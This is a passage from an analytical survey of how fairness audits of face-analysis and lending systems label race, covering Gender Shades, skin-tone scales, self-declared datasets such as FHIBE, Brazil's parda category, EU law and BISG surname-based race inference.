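Disagreement among the classifiers also does not support the claim of an inherited exclusion. Seligman and the other Hamitic writers had a firm view of Ethiopians, and four classifiers that had all learned it would agree in labeling Ethiopian faces White, producing a high score. The score of 0.58 suggests uncertainty, or labels that differ between datasets.

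Khan and Fu offer a simpler explanation. Most Americans of African descent have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so datasets that rely on pictures taken in the United States will contain few East Africans, and classifiers trained on them will have little basis for labeling Ethiopian faces. This is plausible for BFW, where 800 people represent all four categories. It fits FairFace less well, because Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped adding photographs from the United States partway through building the dataset. It is also hard to reconcile with Khan and Fu's own conclusion from the split datasets, that classifiers disagree because their rules conflict and not because the faces are unfamiliar.

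Data cleaning may also have contributed. FairFace discarded faces on which two sets of workers could not agree, and RFW discarded people to whom Face++ gave no consistent race. If workers disagreed more often about Ethiopian faces than Gambian ones, or the software labeled them less consistently, these rules would have removed more Ethiopian faces. The "Black" category would then have narrowed without anyone intending it, whereas the Hamitic writers openly moved people out of theirs. Nobody has checked whether the discarded pictures were disproportionately of East Africans.

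Khan and Fu could not count the East Africans in the four datasets because the datasets don't record ethnic groups. They tested one group from East Africa and one from West Africa, with fewer than 50 faces each, and "Ethiopian" covers dozens of peoples. They also did not ask the people in the photographs what race they considered themselves. A direct test would add several hundred Ethiopian faces, labelled Black, to each training set and measure agreement again on new Ethiopian faces. If the score rose to the Gambian level, a shortage of photographs would be enough to explain the gap. To find out whether the labelling was also at fault, someone would have to show Ethiopian faces to the kind of workers who labelled FairFace and record which race they chose.

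## Skin tone and self-declared race as replacements, 2018 to 2026

From 2018, researchers who distrusted racial labels guessed from photographs began to replace them. Some recorded skin tone, which requires no racial category, and others asked the people in the pictures to describe themselves.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that guesses from a portrait whether someone is a man or a woman. It labelled skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black in the United States have skin of many shades, so a dataset can include many Black faces but hardly any dark-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Cameras' default settings suit lighter skin, which was a technical reason to expect trouble with darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru still thought race labels suitable for auditing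 predictions of reoffending.

Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of 1,270 members of the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, and a dermatologist decided the final label from the photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", so that a one-point error would seldom change a face's group. They ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in spring 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces that each system misclassified. The last column comes from August 2018, when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test.

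| System | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

In 2017, Microsoft's system misclassified about 6.3% of the portraits overall and IBM's about 12.1%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but at least 61% of each system's errors.

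The labels describe skin type, but Buolamwini and Gebru chose the parliaments partly by geography, and skin type and geography nearly coincide in their data. About 97% of the darker-skinned members sat in African parliaments. Any other difference between African and Nordic portraits, such as the camera or the usual hairstyles, could therefore look like an effect of skin type. They checked this with the South African parliament, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that parliament and nobody else. Only about 27 of the members were lighter-skinned women, so a true error rate of up to one in ten for them could have produced no errors by chance, but even that is less than half the rate for darker-skinned women.

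Differences in photography between countries are therefore a poor explanation for the gap. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

### How far the errors have fallen

All three companies released new versions of their software within about seven months of the audit, and their errors on darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, did much worse in August 2018. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. The contrast suggests that being named publicly pushed companies to act, although nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017.

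The companies did not have the portraits, but *Gender Shades* named the six parliaments, so a developer could have collected similar portraits and tuned a system to them. Error rates also depended on which faces were counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Buolamwini and Raji found 17.0%, because IBM counted only faces that its software classified with at least 99% confidence.

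Nobody can update those columns. IBM has stopped making face-analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier in 2023, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer supplies the portraits because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, now covers many of them.

Later tests on other faces also found gaps. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) compared Amazon's software with two open-source programs, InsightFace and DeepFace. Errors were more common for women the study categorised as unattractive, and the difference was largest in DeepFace. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested faces from the Global South. Face++ had one of the two largest gaps between men and women in that test, despite its low error on the parliamentary portraits in 2018.

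*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested gender classifiers on AI-generated faces. InsightFace and DeepFace each correctly classified only 58.5% of the Black women's faces made by a recent version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and fewer than 40% of those from an older version. A classifier from the FairFace project was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every racial category. The correct gender for each face was whatever the researchers had asked the generator to draw, so some of the errors may be the generator's. The comparison between classifiers still holds, because all of them were tested on the same faces. Large errors on darker-skinned women are avoidable, but a developer who picks a free program today may still get them.

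### A scale made for sunburn

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in the 1970s to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light that would treat skin disease without burning the patient. The scale classifies people by whether their skin burns or tans in the sun. It originally had four types, meant for white patients, and he later added types V and VI for people with brown and black skin.

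The Fitzpatrick scale is based on how skin burns, which makes it a weak measure of colour. Two people of the same colour can burn differently, and someone who has spent little time in the sun may misjudge how they would react. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that three of the six types can apply to people seen as white, which leaves three for everybody else. Annotators cannot tell from a photograph how somebody burns, so most Fitzpatrick labels in image datasets are judgements of colour that use the scale's numbers.

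In 2021, John Howard and colleagues, who test face recognition for the US Department of Homeland Security, gave volunteers the standard medical questionnaire for the Fitzpatrick scale in person and measured their skin tone with a purpose-built device. The questionnaire predicted the measured skin tone poorly. This is stronger evidence against the scale than disagreement between people looking at photographs, because the volunteers knew how their own skin reacted to the sun.

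### Ten shades

The Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk studies how skin tone affects people's treatment within racial groups as well as between them. His Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten colour swatches, a compromise between detail and ease of use. Annotators pick the swatch that best matches the person. An older chart by the Austrian anthropologist Felix von Luschan, which anthropologists once used to sort people into races, had 36 shades. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi et al., 2023) argues that so many shades make the task too hard and may reduce agreement.

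Schumann and colleagues, most of them at Google and one of them Monk, tested whether people can use the ten swatches consistently. They photographed 19 people who together covered the whole scale, in good and poor light, and Monk gave each person a reference value. Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated 18 of the 19. Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then rated all the pictures, with five annotators from each country rating each image.

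| Raters | Group's median rating within one point of Monk's | Average distance from Monk's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographers, India | 16 of 18 people | 0.78 points |
| Photographers, United States | 15 of 18 people | 0.84 points |
| Annotators, all five countries | 18 of 19 people | 0.78 points |

Schumann and colleagues also report the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated rather than between raters. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across the five countries when annotators rated the same person in many pictures. These subjects were chosen to run from the lightest to the darkest shade, which makes a high score easier to get because raters seldom confuse the extremes. This wide range is not the main reason for the high scores, though, since they stayed between 0.875 and 0.91 on 86,809 faces from ordinary web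 photographs, most of them light-skinned.

The one-point tolerance is fairly generous, since a rater who picked swatches at random would land within it 28% of the time. The reference is also Monk's own judgement, so the figures show that others can learn to see the scale as he does, which is evidence of reliability more than validity.

Ratings also differed between countries by more than chance would explain. Indian photographers mostly rated one person as shades 3 to 5, while American photographers mostly chose 5 to 7. An auditor who counted shades 1 to 5 as lighter and 6 to 10 as darker could put that person in either group, depending on where the photographers lived. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two raters from each of five regions, or at least ten in all, whereas most datasets have three.

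In a pilot study, dermatologists tried to judge the skin under people's clothes, as they would in a clinic, while photographers judged the skin as it appeared in the picture. Schumann and colleagues chose photographers because they wanted skin tone as other people see it. That is the right choice for studying discrimination, but it makes a Monk label closer to perceived race than one would expect from its neutral swatches. Earlier research had found that a person's presumed race can change how dark their skin looks to others. In *Skin Deep* (2023), annotators agreed more about skin tone when they saw a face than when they saw only a patch of skin. This may be because a face gives better clues about the lighting, or because annotators share assumptions about what someone with that face ought to look like.

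### Measuring colour by instrument

An instrument called a colorimeter shines a known light on the skin and records what comes back. Researchers often reduce the reading to one number, the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*)

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is yellowness. Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an angle of 45°, which is "light" in the usual bands. With the same b* and an L* of 55, the angle is 18°, which is "tan", two bands darker.

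Software can calculate the same angle from a photograph's pixels, but lighting affects the result, and underexposure alone could move a face from "light" to "tan". Howard and colleagues found that estimates from different photographs of the same person varied widely, and that only tighter control of the camera, background and surroundings reduced the variation. They also showed that these noisy estimates can mislead an auditor about which trait explains a system's errors. A careful audit by skin tone therefore needs measurements taken in person, or at least pictures taken under controlled conditions, and most existing face datasets have neither.

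Researchers still calculate skin tone from pixels when they have no alternative. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, studied AI-generated portraits, which cannot be measured with a colorimeter. They compute a skin-tone angle from each face and convert it to a Fitzpatrick type. They do not infer race from the pictures because they consider it "not reliably inferable from appearance alone". Yet they often prompt the image generator for a "Black" or an "Asian" doctor, since the employment statistics they rely on use racial categories. They acknowledge that meeting a racial target does not guarantee any particular mix of skin tones. Their results held when they switched to the Monk scale, which suggests that the choice of scale matters little, but the lighting in the pictures would affect measurements on both scales.

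### What skin tone leaves out

Skin tone scales rank people only from light to dark, so they can merge groups that a system treats very differently. Many East Asians and Eastern Europeans have light skin, so an auditor using only Fitzpatrick types would have grouped them together and missed one of the largest gaps in false positives that NIST found in 2019.

A scale from light to dark is incomplete even as a measure of skin colour, because skin also varies from red to yellow, as researchers at Sony pointed out in 2023. Discrimination can also happen without a picture of the person, as when an employer rejects an application because of the name on it or when software scores loans.

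### Asking people: Casual Conversations

Facebook, now Meta, paid people to appear in its Casual Conversations dataset, which it released in 2021. The dataset contains more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 adults in the United States, who agreed to this use of their likenesses and gave their own age and gender. Caner Hazirbas and colleagues used it to test the five winning entries in a competition to detect faked videos, and found that the entries did worse on some groups, including people with darker skin.

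The second version has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people, about half of them from Asia, 42.5% from Latin America and the rest from the United States. Participants also reported details such as their language and any disability. Neither version asks for race, and annotators label skin tone in both, so a dataset known for self-description still relies on outside opinion for the attribute closest to race. Schumann and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that a person's own account and other people's perceptions are suited to different questions.

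### FHIBE

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. They chose from six Fitzpatrick types for their natural skin tone and again for their apparent tone in each picture. Checkers could add a different opinion about the apparent tone but could not overwrite the participant's answer. Participants may withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the payment.

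Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 more for checking, legal work and software, or about $74 for each image it kept. FairFace had ten times as many photographs as Sony kept, but its makers took them from the web without asking permission.

Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, from finding faces to matching them. Models tended to work best for younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst for older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern changed from model to model. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on men with type II skin and African ancestry, while another detector, MTCNN, did best on women with the same skin type and ancestry.

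Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities when they combined skin tone with ancestry than when they used either alone, which is some evidence that neither can substitute for the other. Part of the increase may come from small group sizes. Dividing people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, and chance alone can produce a wide gap between groups that small, as in the census data. The researchers compared only groups of at least ten people when they looked for the best and worst, and applied a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

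FHIBE's detailed labels are most useful for finding the cause of a gap in accuracy. On FHIBE, software that detects people was more accurate for those with darker skin. On FACET, a dataset from Meta, it was more accurate for those with lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the difference for one model to how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference between skin tones. Face-matching models did worse on women largely because women's hairstyles varied more between pictures. Labels for skin tone or gender alone would not have shown that poses and hair caused part of these gaps.

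### Is ancestry a continental scheme?

FHIBE replaces race with ancestry, which Xiang and colleagues consider more stable than racial categories that vary by country. Participants choose from 20 subregions grouped into five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Xiang and colleagues report their headline results by region, so at that level FHIBE reproduces a continental scheme.

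FHIBE has five regions, the same number as Blumenbach's categories, but the boundaries are different. Blumenbach put Moroccans, Arabs and northern Indians with Europeans, and the 1997 US directive did the same with Moroccans and Arabs. FHIBE puts Moroccans in Africa, and Arabs and Indians in Asia with the Chinese. Its regions follow the continents, so no naturalist or geneticist would have drawn them this way from skulls or genes. The Americas region is the least clear, because it could describe an Indigenous Peruvian or someone whose Italian great-grandparents settled in Buenos Aires.

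The subregions, which resemble those the United Nations uses for statistics, fix much of this problem. They let an auditor separate East Africans from West Africans, which was not possible with the four datasets that Khan and Fu compared. But if someone chooses only "Africa", FHIBE counts that person in every African subregion. Many descendants of enslaved people do not know which part of Africa their ancestors came from, so their answers would make the subregions look more alike than they are.

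Most people of African ancestry in FHIBE live in Africa, and 44.7% of the dataset's pictures come from there, compared with 6.0% from North America. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that participants had to pass an English test and that Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas. A result for "African ancestry" in this dataset may therefore be weak evidence about Black Americans.

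Self-description also depends on honest answers. Hutiri and Hoag write that the benchmark takes attributes such as age and pronouns "at face value", since nobody can check them. Recruiting companies paid more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pose as members. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images from 1,718 people, some of them apparently copied from the internet. The removed images more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Checkers then found online pictures of 14 people in a sample of 400 remaining participants, so roughly 3.5% of those who remained may also have been impostors.

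### Parda

All candidates for office in Brazil declare their race or colour using the census categories, which provides a large set of self-declared labels that researchers don't have to buy. In August 2026, Diano and colleagues published a benchmark they built from these declarations, covering 5,103 elected politicians. The task is to match 547,519 video frames against official portraits of 70,861 people.

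The Brazilian census categories are white, black, yellow (people of East Asian descent), indigenous and *parda*. In the 2022 census, *parda* was the largest at 45.3% of the population, followed by white at 43.5% and black at 10.2%. Dictionaries translate the word as "brown" or "mixed-race", but Diano and colleagues leave it in Portuguese because the category is based on appearance and social perception, not descent.

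American forms have no equivalent of *parda*. Their category for two or more races covers people who tick several boxes, while *parda* is a single answer. Brazilian law on racial equality counts *parda* and black people together as the black population, so an auditor comparing the two countries could reasonably group *parda* people with Black Americans, while one who translated the word as "mixed-race" would put them in a different group. The choice affects how nearly half of Brazil's population is classified, and face datasets such as FairFace have no category for *parda* people.

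Recent election rules support the warning from Diano and colleagues about electoral quotas and public funding. Since 2020, Brazilian parties have had to share public campaign money with black and *parda* candidates, and a 2021 constitutional amendment made votes for them count double when the state divides certain funds between parties. A candidate who might once have declared white can now bring in money by declaring *parda*. Candidates declare their race again at each election, and some have changed their declaration. The incentive applies mainly at the boundary between white and *parda*. If people whom others see as white move into the *parda* group, the faces in the two groups become more alike, and an audit would tend to understate any disparity between them, even though each label would still correctly record what the person declared.

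The benchmark's results are also hard to interpret because the groups differed mainly on frames where the model usually failed. Diano and colleagues tested one face-recognition model on frames they had divided into easy, medium and hard. The model found the right person first time in 99.97% of easy frames and 98.97% of medium ones, with little difference between groups, but in only 19.1% of hard ones. On the hard frames, it did best with white politicians, less well with black and *parda* politicians, whose rates were similar, and worst with yellow and indigenous politicians.

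But the researchers sorted the frames by how similar recognition software rated each one to the person's portrait, which is almost the same as sorting by whether a model would recognise it. Easy frames were therefore bound to give near-perfect results for every group, though the groups could still differ in how many of their frames were hard. The order of the groups also changed with the test. When the test allowed for faces missing from the portrait collection, indigenous politicians had the best results and yellow politicians still had the worst.

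### What the standard and the law ask for

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, is the part of the international standard on biometric testing that covers demographic groups. It sets requirements for estimating and reporting how a system's performance varies between groups, and gives guidance on how to specify who belongs to which group, including by phenotype. Testers therefore have to state what their groups are. The standard sets no limit on the size of the differences between groups.

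Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take steps to detect and correct them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The article names no racial categories and does not require providers to collect data on race.

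The GDPR normally restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, including self-declared race. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act makes an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The AI system's provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

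Under this arrangement, a provider could be expected to try skin tone first, as less sensitive data that might be enough. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a protected characteristic indirectly, and an auditor who uses skin tone in place of race relies on it to do that. The Act also bans software that infers an individual's race from biometric data, but it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, so the ban does not cover a dataset builder who labels faces as FairFace did.

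The Act's list of high-risk systems excludes software that only confirms people are who they say they are, and it excludes the checking of travel documents at borders. The airport gate in the invented audit would therefore probably not be high-risk, and its operator could not rely on paragraph 5 to record travellers' race. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules beyond their original date of August 2026. If the proposed wording applies, the gate's operator could ask travellers for their race, as long as it needed the answers to test for bias and met the safeguards.

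## Race inferred by statistical models, 2009 to 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and to prevent this, the regulation that implements it generally bars them from asking applicants their race. Mortgages are the main exception, because another law requires lenders to report each applicant's race. Applicants may still decline to answer, and *STRATA* (2025) notes that a substantial share of mortgage records lack the information. Someone auditing car loans has borrowers' names, addresses and interest rates, but not their race.

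Auditors usually fill in missing race data with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Marc Elliott and colleagues described the method in 2009 as a way to study health records that lacked race, and US regulators later adopted it for fair-lending analysis.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

Let r stand for a race, s for a surname and g for the place where someone lives. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with that surname in that place belongs to race r:

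P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) ÷ (the same product added up over all races)

P(r | s) is the proportion of people with the surname who belong to race r. P(g | r, s) is the proportion of people of that race and surname who live in the place. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities for all the races add up to one.

The census does not publish the second quantity. It gives the racial make-up of each neighbourhood but not, for example, where Black people called Smith live. BISG therefore uses P(g | r), the proportion of everyone of race r who lives in the place:

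P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the same product added up over all races)

The substitution is correct only if, among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

In *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US fair-lending law, worked through the example of someone named Smith in California.

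| Group | Share of Smiths in the group | Share of the group living in California | Product | Estimate for a Smith in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |
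| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |

The products add up to 8.06%, so the probability that this Smith is Black is 1.34 ÷ 8.06, or 16.6%, down from 22.2% based on the surname alone. The address lowers the figure because only 6% of Black Americans live in California, compared with 12% of the whole population. It more than triples the Hispanic figure because Hispanic Americans are more likely than the population as a whole to live there. In its audits the CFPB uses much smaller areas, usually census block groups. Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), a consultancy's critique, gives the example of a Ms Smith in a Washington, D.C. neighbourhood where 67% of residents are white. BISG gives her a 74.7% probability of being white and a 20.4% probability of being Black.

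The six groups come from the census surname list, which follows the federal categories of 1997. The list covers 151,671 surnames, each held by at least 100 people, which together account for about 90% of the population. The CFPB excludes people whose surnames are not on the list from the analysis.

Surname and location are often not independent within a racial group, because relatives tend to share a surname and a race, and many live near one another. The CFPB notes that the estimates would be less accurate if Black people called Jones preferred to live in a particular neighbourhood more than other Black people did. Greengard and Gelman's *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) corrects for this by adjusting the probabilities to match where people with each surname live, according to voter records.

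The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. A randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't Black 95% of the time. The results for Hispanic, white and Asian applicants were about as good. The method was almost useless for American Indians and Alaska Natives. It gave 21 applicants a better than even chance of belonging to that group, but only three of them had reported that they did. An audit that relied on BISG could therefore hardly examine American Indians, who had the most false positives in NIST's mugshot tests.

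### The Ally Bank case

Ally, one of the largest US car lenders, made most of its loans through dealers. It set an interest rate for each buyer according to risk, let the dealer charge more, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties. The agencies had concluded that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers paid higher markups than similar white borrowers between April 2011 and December 2013.

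The auto lender Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated it from their names and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), then added up the probabilities. For example, a borrower with about a 75% probability of being white and a 20% probability of being Black counted as three-quarters of a white borrower and a fifth of a Black one. The CFPB did not publish its method until September 2014, nine months after the settlement with Ally.

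In *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee used internal CFPB memos to attack the estimates. They reported that CFPB officials knew BISG could identify only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants in a dataset where race was known, and believed that some commercial methods identified individuals more accurately. Officials chose BISG anyway because it uses public data, which lets lenders run the same test on themselves. The staff also accused the CFPB of refusing to control for other causes of the differences in markups. A second committee report objected that the case against Ally relied on BISG statistics instead of evidence that the company had treated anyone differently because of race.

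The figure of 19 in 100 is a weak objection to the estimate of the total. If 100 borrowers each have a 30% chance of being Black, about 30 probably are, even though nobody can say which. The figure also depends on the probability the CFPB required before it counted someone as identified. In its mortgage test, 39% of Black applicants were given at least an 80% probability of being Black, and 60% were given at least a 50% probability.

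The objection is stronger for the payments, since a cheque has to go to a named person. Under the order, the two agencies would find the victims from loan data, and in 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the government was using a race test to decide whom to pay.

Adding up probabilities also produced an error in the mortgage test, overstating the number of Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants by 12%. The CFPB suggests this is because BISG's probabilities are based on the whole population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. If the Ally count were too high by the same proportion, the number of borrowers would be about 210,000 instead of 235,000. The Ally error may be smaller, since car buyers are probably more like the general population than mortgage applicants are.

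The complaint about other causes of the difference in markups does not depend on the quality of the race labels. Credit history, for example, could explain part of the difference even if every borrower's race were recorded perfectly. No court had ruled on any of this by November 2015, because the CFPB had settled or closed every such case against a car lender. In 2018 Congress cancelled the CFPB's guidance on car lending but left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unchanged.

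Some analysts turn the probabilities into definite labels by assigning people to a group when their probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%. The CFPB advises against this. In its test, an 80% threshold classified 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, while 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. It also warns that thresholds can make the differences between groups look smaller than they are.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

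The direction of that distortion depends on who gets the wrong label. The invented gate wrongly rejects 10% of group A and 20% of group B. If 1,000 people from each group use it and a model then labels 200 from each group as members of the other, both labelled groups still have 1,000 people. In the table, the 200 mislabelled members of A are always chosen at random, so 20 of them were rejected. The table varies only which members of B are mislabelled.

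| Mislabelled members of B | Rejections in the group labelled A | Rejections in the group labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 80 + 40 = 120 (12%) | 160 + 20 = 180 (18%) | 6 points |
| 200 whom the gate accepted | 80 + 0 = 80 (8%) | 200 + 20 = 220 (22%) | 14 points |
| All 200 whom it rejected | 80 + 200 = 280 (28%) | 0 + 20 = 20 (2%) | −26 points |

The true gap is ten points. Random labelling errors shrink it to six, because each labelled group contains a fifth of the other group's members. When the gate accepted all the mislabelled members of B, the gap grows to 14, because group B loses only people who were accepted. In the last row the sign flips, and the gate appears to disadvantage group A.

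In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove a general version of the result in the first row. Suppose an auditor has the correct probabilities and puts each person in the more likely of two groups. If names have no connection with the outcome among people of the same race in the same area, the measured gap in that area is always too small. The shortfall is the true gap multiplied by the sum of the error rates in the two labelled groups. Here that is 10 × (0.2 + 0.2), or four points.

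The labels are 80% accurate in all three rows, so an auditor cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether the measured gap is too small, too large or the wrong way round. The last row is extreme because it requires every rejected member of B to be mislabeled. The middle row is more realistic because it only requires something that affects both the label and the outcome, as an address easily can.

### Insurance premiums in North Carolina

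In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang used voter records from North Carolina, where people declare their race when they register. They took 1,851,858 voters with driving licences from 100 ZIP codes and assigned each one the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The standard driver had a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord.

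Xin and colleagues inferred race with BIFSG, a version of BISG that also uses first names, and gave each voter the most probable label. Of the 433,825 voters who had declared themselves Black, the model labelled 280,480 as Black (65%) and 140,072 as White (32%). It also labelled 82,036 White voters as Black. The 73.9% accuracy that Xin and colleagues report for Black voters is the proportion of people labelled Black who had declared themselves Black.

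The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, in dollars.

| Group | Self-declared race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

For the "mixing alone" column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-declared group, then compared the groups the model had assigned. This isolates the effect of putting people in the wrong group. The people labelled Black, more than a fifth of whom were white, averaged $2.08 above the average premium for white voters. The people labelled White, who included 140,072 Black voters, averaged $0.37 above it. The difference is $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

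With the real premiums, the estimated gap was $3.42, about 30% more than the true gap. Address affects both the price and the label. A Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code is more likely to be labelled White and probably pays close to the white average, while a white voter in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely to be labelled Black and probably pays more than other white voters. The model therefore tends to mislabel people whose premiums resemble the other group's, which makes the groups look further apart than they are, as in the middle row of the gate example.

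Xin and colleagues found support for this explanation. The model's errors were larger in ZIP codes where the racial mix differed more from the state's, and the errors that remained after they accounted for this were still correlated with premiums. Even with the usual controls for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $2.27 with inferred race and $1.74 with self-declared race.

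Inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters and "Others" and understated it for Hispanic and Asian voters. Mixing always narrowed the gap here, while the link between address and price widened it by an amount that varied between groups. Earlier research on lending had also found errors in both directions. Two studies of mortgages, one commissioned by a trade association for lenders, found that BISG exaggerated disparities, and later work on loan approvals found that it understated them.

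The North Carolina data are probably close to a worst case for inflation. The premiums are estimates for a standard driver, not what these voters paid, and they vary only with ZIP code, age and sex. Car dealers set markups one customer at a time, so the address would explain less of the price in a case like Ally's.

Insurance regulators have nevertheless planned to rely on such methods. In 2023 Colorado drafted a rule that would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race with BIFSG every year and test whether their decisions and premiums differed by race. New York told insurers in 2024 that they could use race "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies". Xin and colleagues suggest treating such tests as a first check, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also mention a British proposal for a trusted third party to hold people's own answers about their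 race and run the audits without showing the answers to the company.

### Better guesses and better estimates

Language models can now guess race from names more accurately than BISG. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave six models people's full names and counties and asked them to choose a racial group. He checked the answers against self-declared race for 10,000 voters in Florida and 10,000 in North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

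| Method | Overall accuracy, Florida | Black voters found, Florida | Overall accuracy, North Carolina | Black voters found, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full name and county | 83.8% | 81.7% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| BISG, surname and county | 68.2% | 48.8% | 68.9% | 53.1% |

Part of the improvement comes from first names, which BISG does not use. When Dasanaike removed them from the input to GPT-4o, another of the models, its accuracy in Florida fell by almost nine points. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. North Carolina's voter file may have been in the models' training data, because the state publishes it online, but the results were just as good in Florida, which supplies its file only on request.

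Dasanaike also found that language models were less likely than BISG to label minority voters in wealthy areas as White, the kind of error that distorted the North Carolina premiums. Adding metadata such as party registration raised accuracy to 86.7%, but a more accurate label is not always better for an audit. If an auditor used these labels to test software that targets voters, the racial categories would partly reflect party registration, and the auditor could mistake a difference between parties for a difference between races.

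Researchers have also improved BISG. One version accounts for errors in the census counts, and another estimates probabilities for rare surnames by comparing them with similar ones. Chasalow and colleagues replace the census surname table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, so the method can work in countries without such a table. The lists cannot serve as labels by themselves. Their Asian list included "Lee", for example, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The method corrects for this by comparing where the listed names are common with where each group lives.

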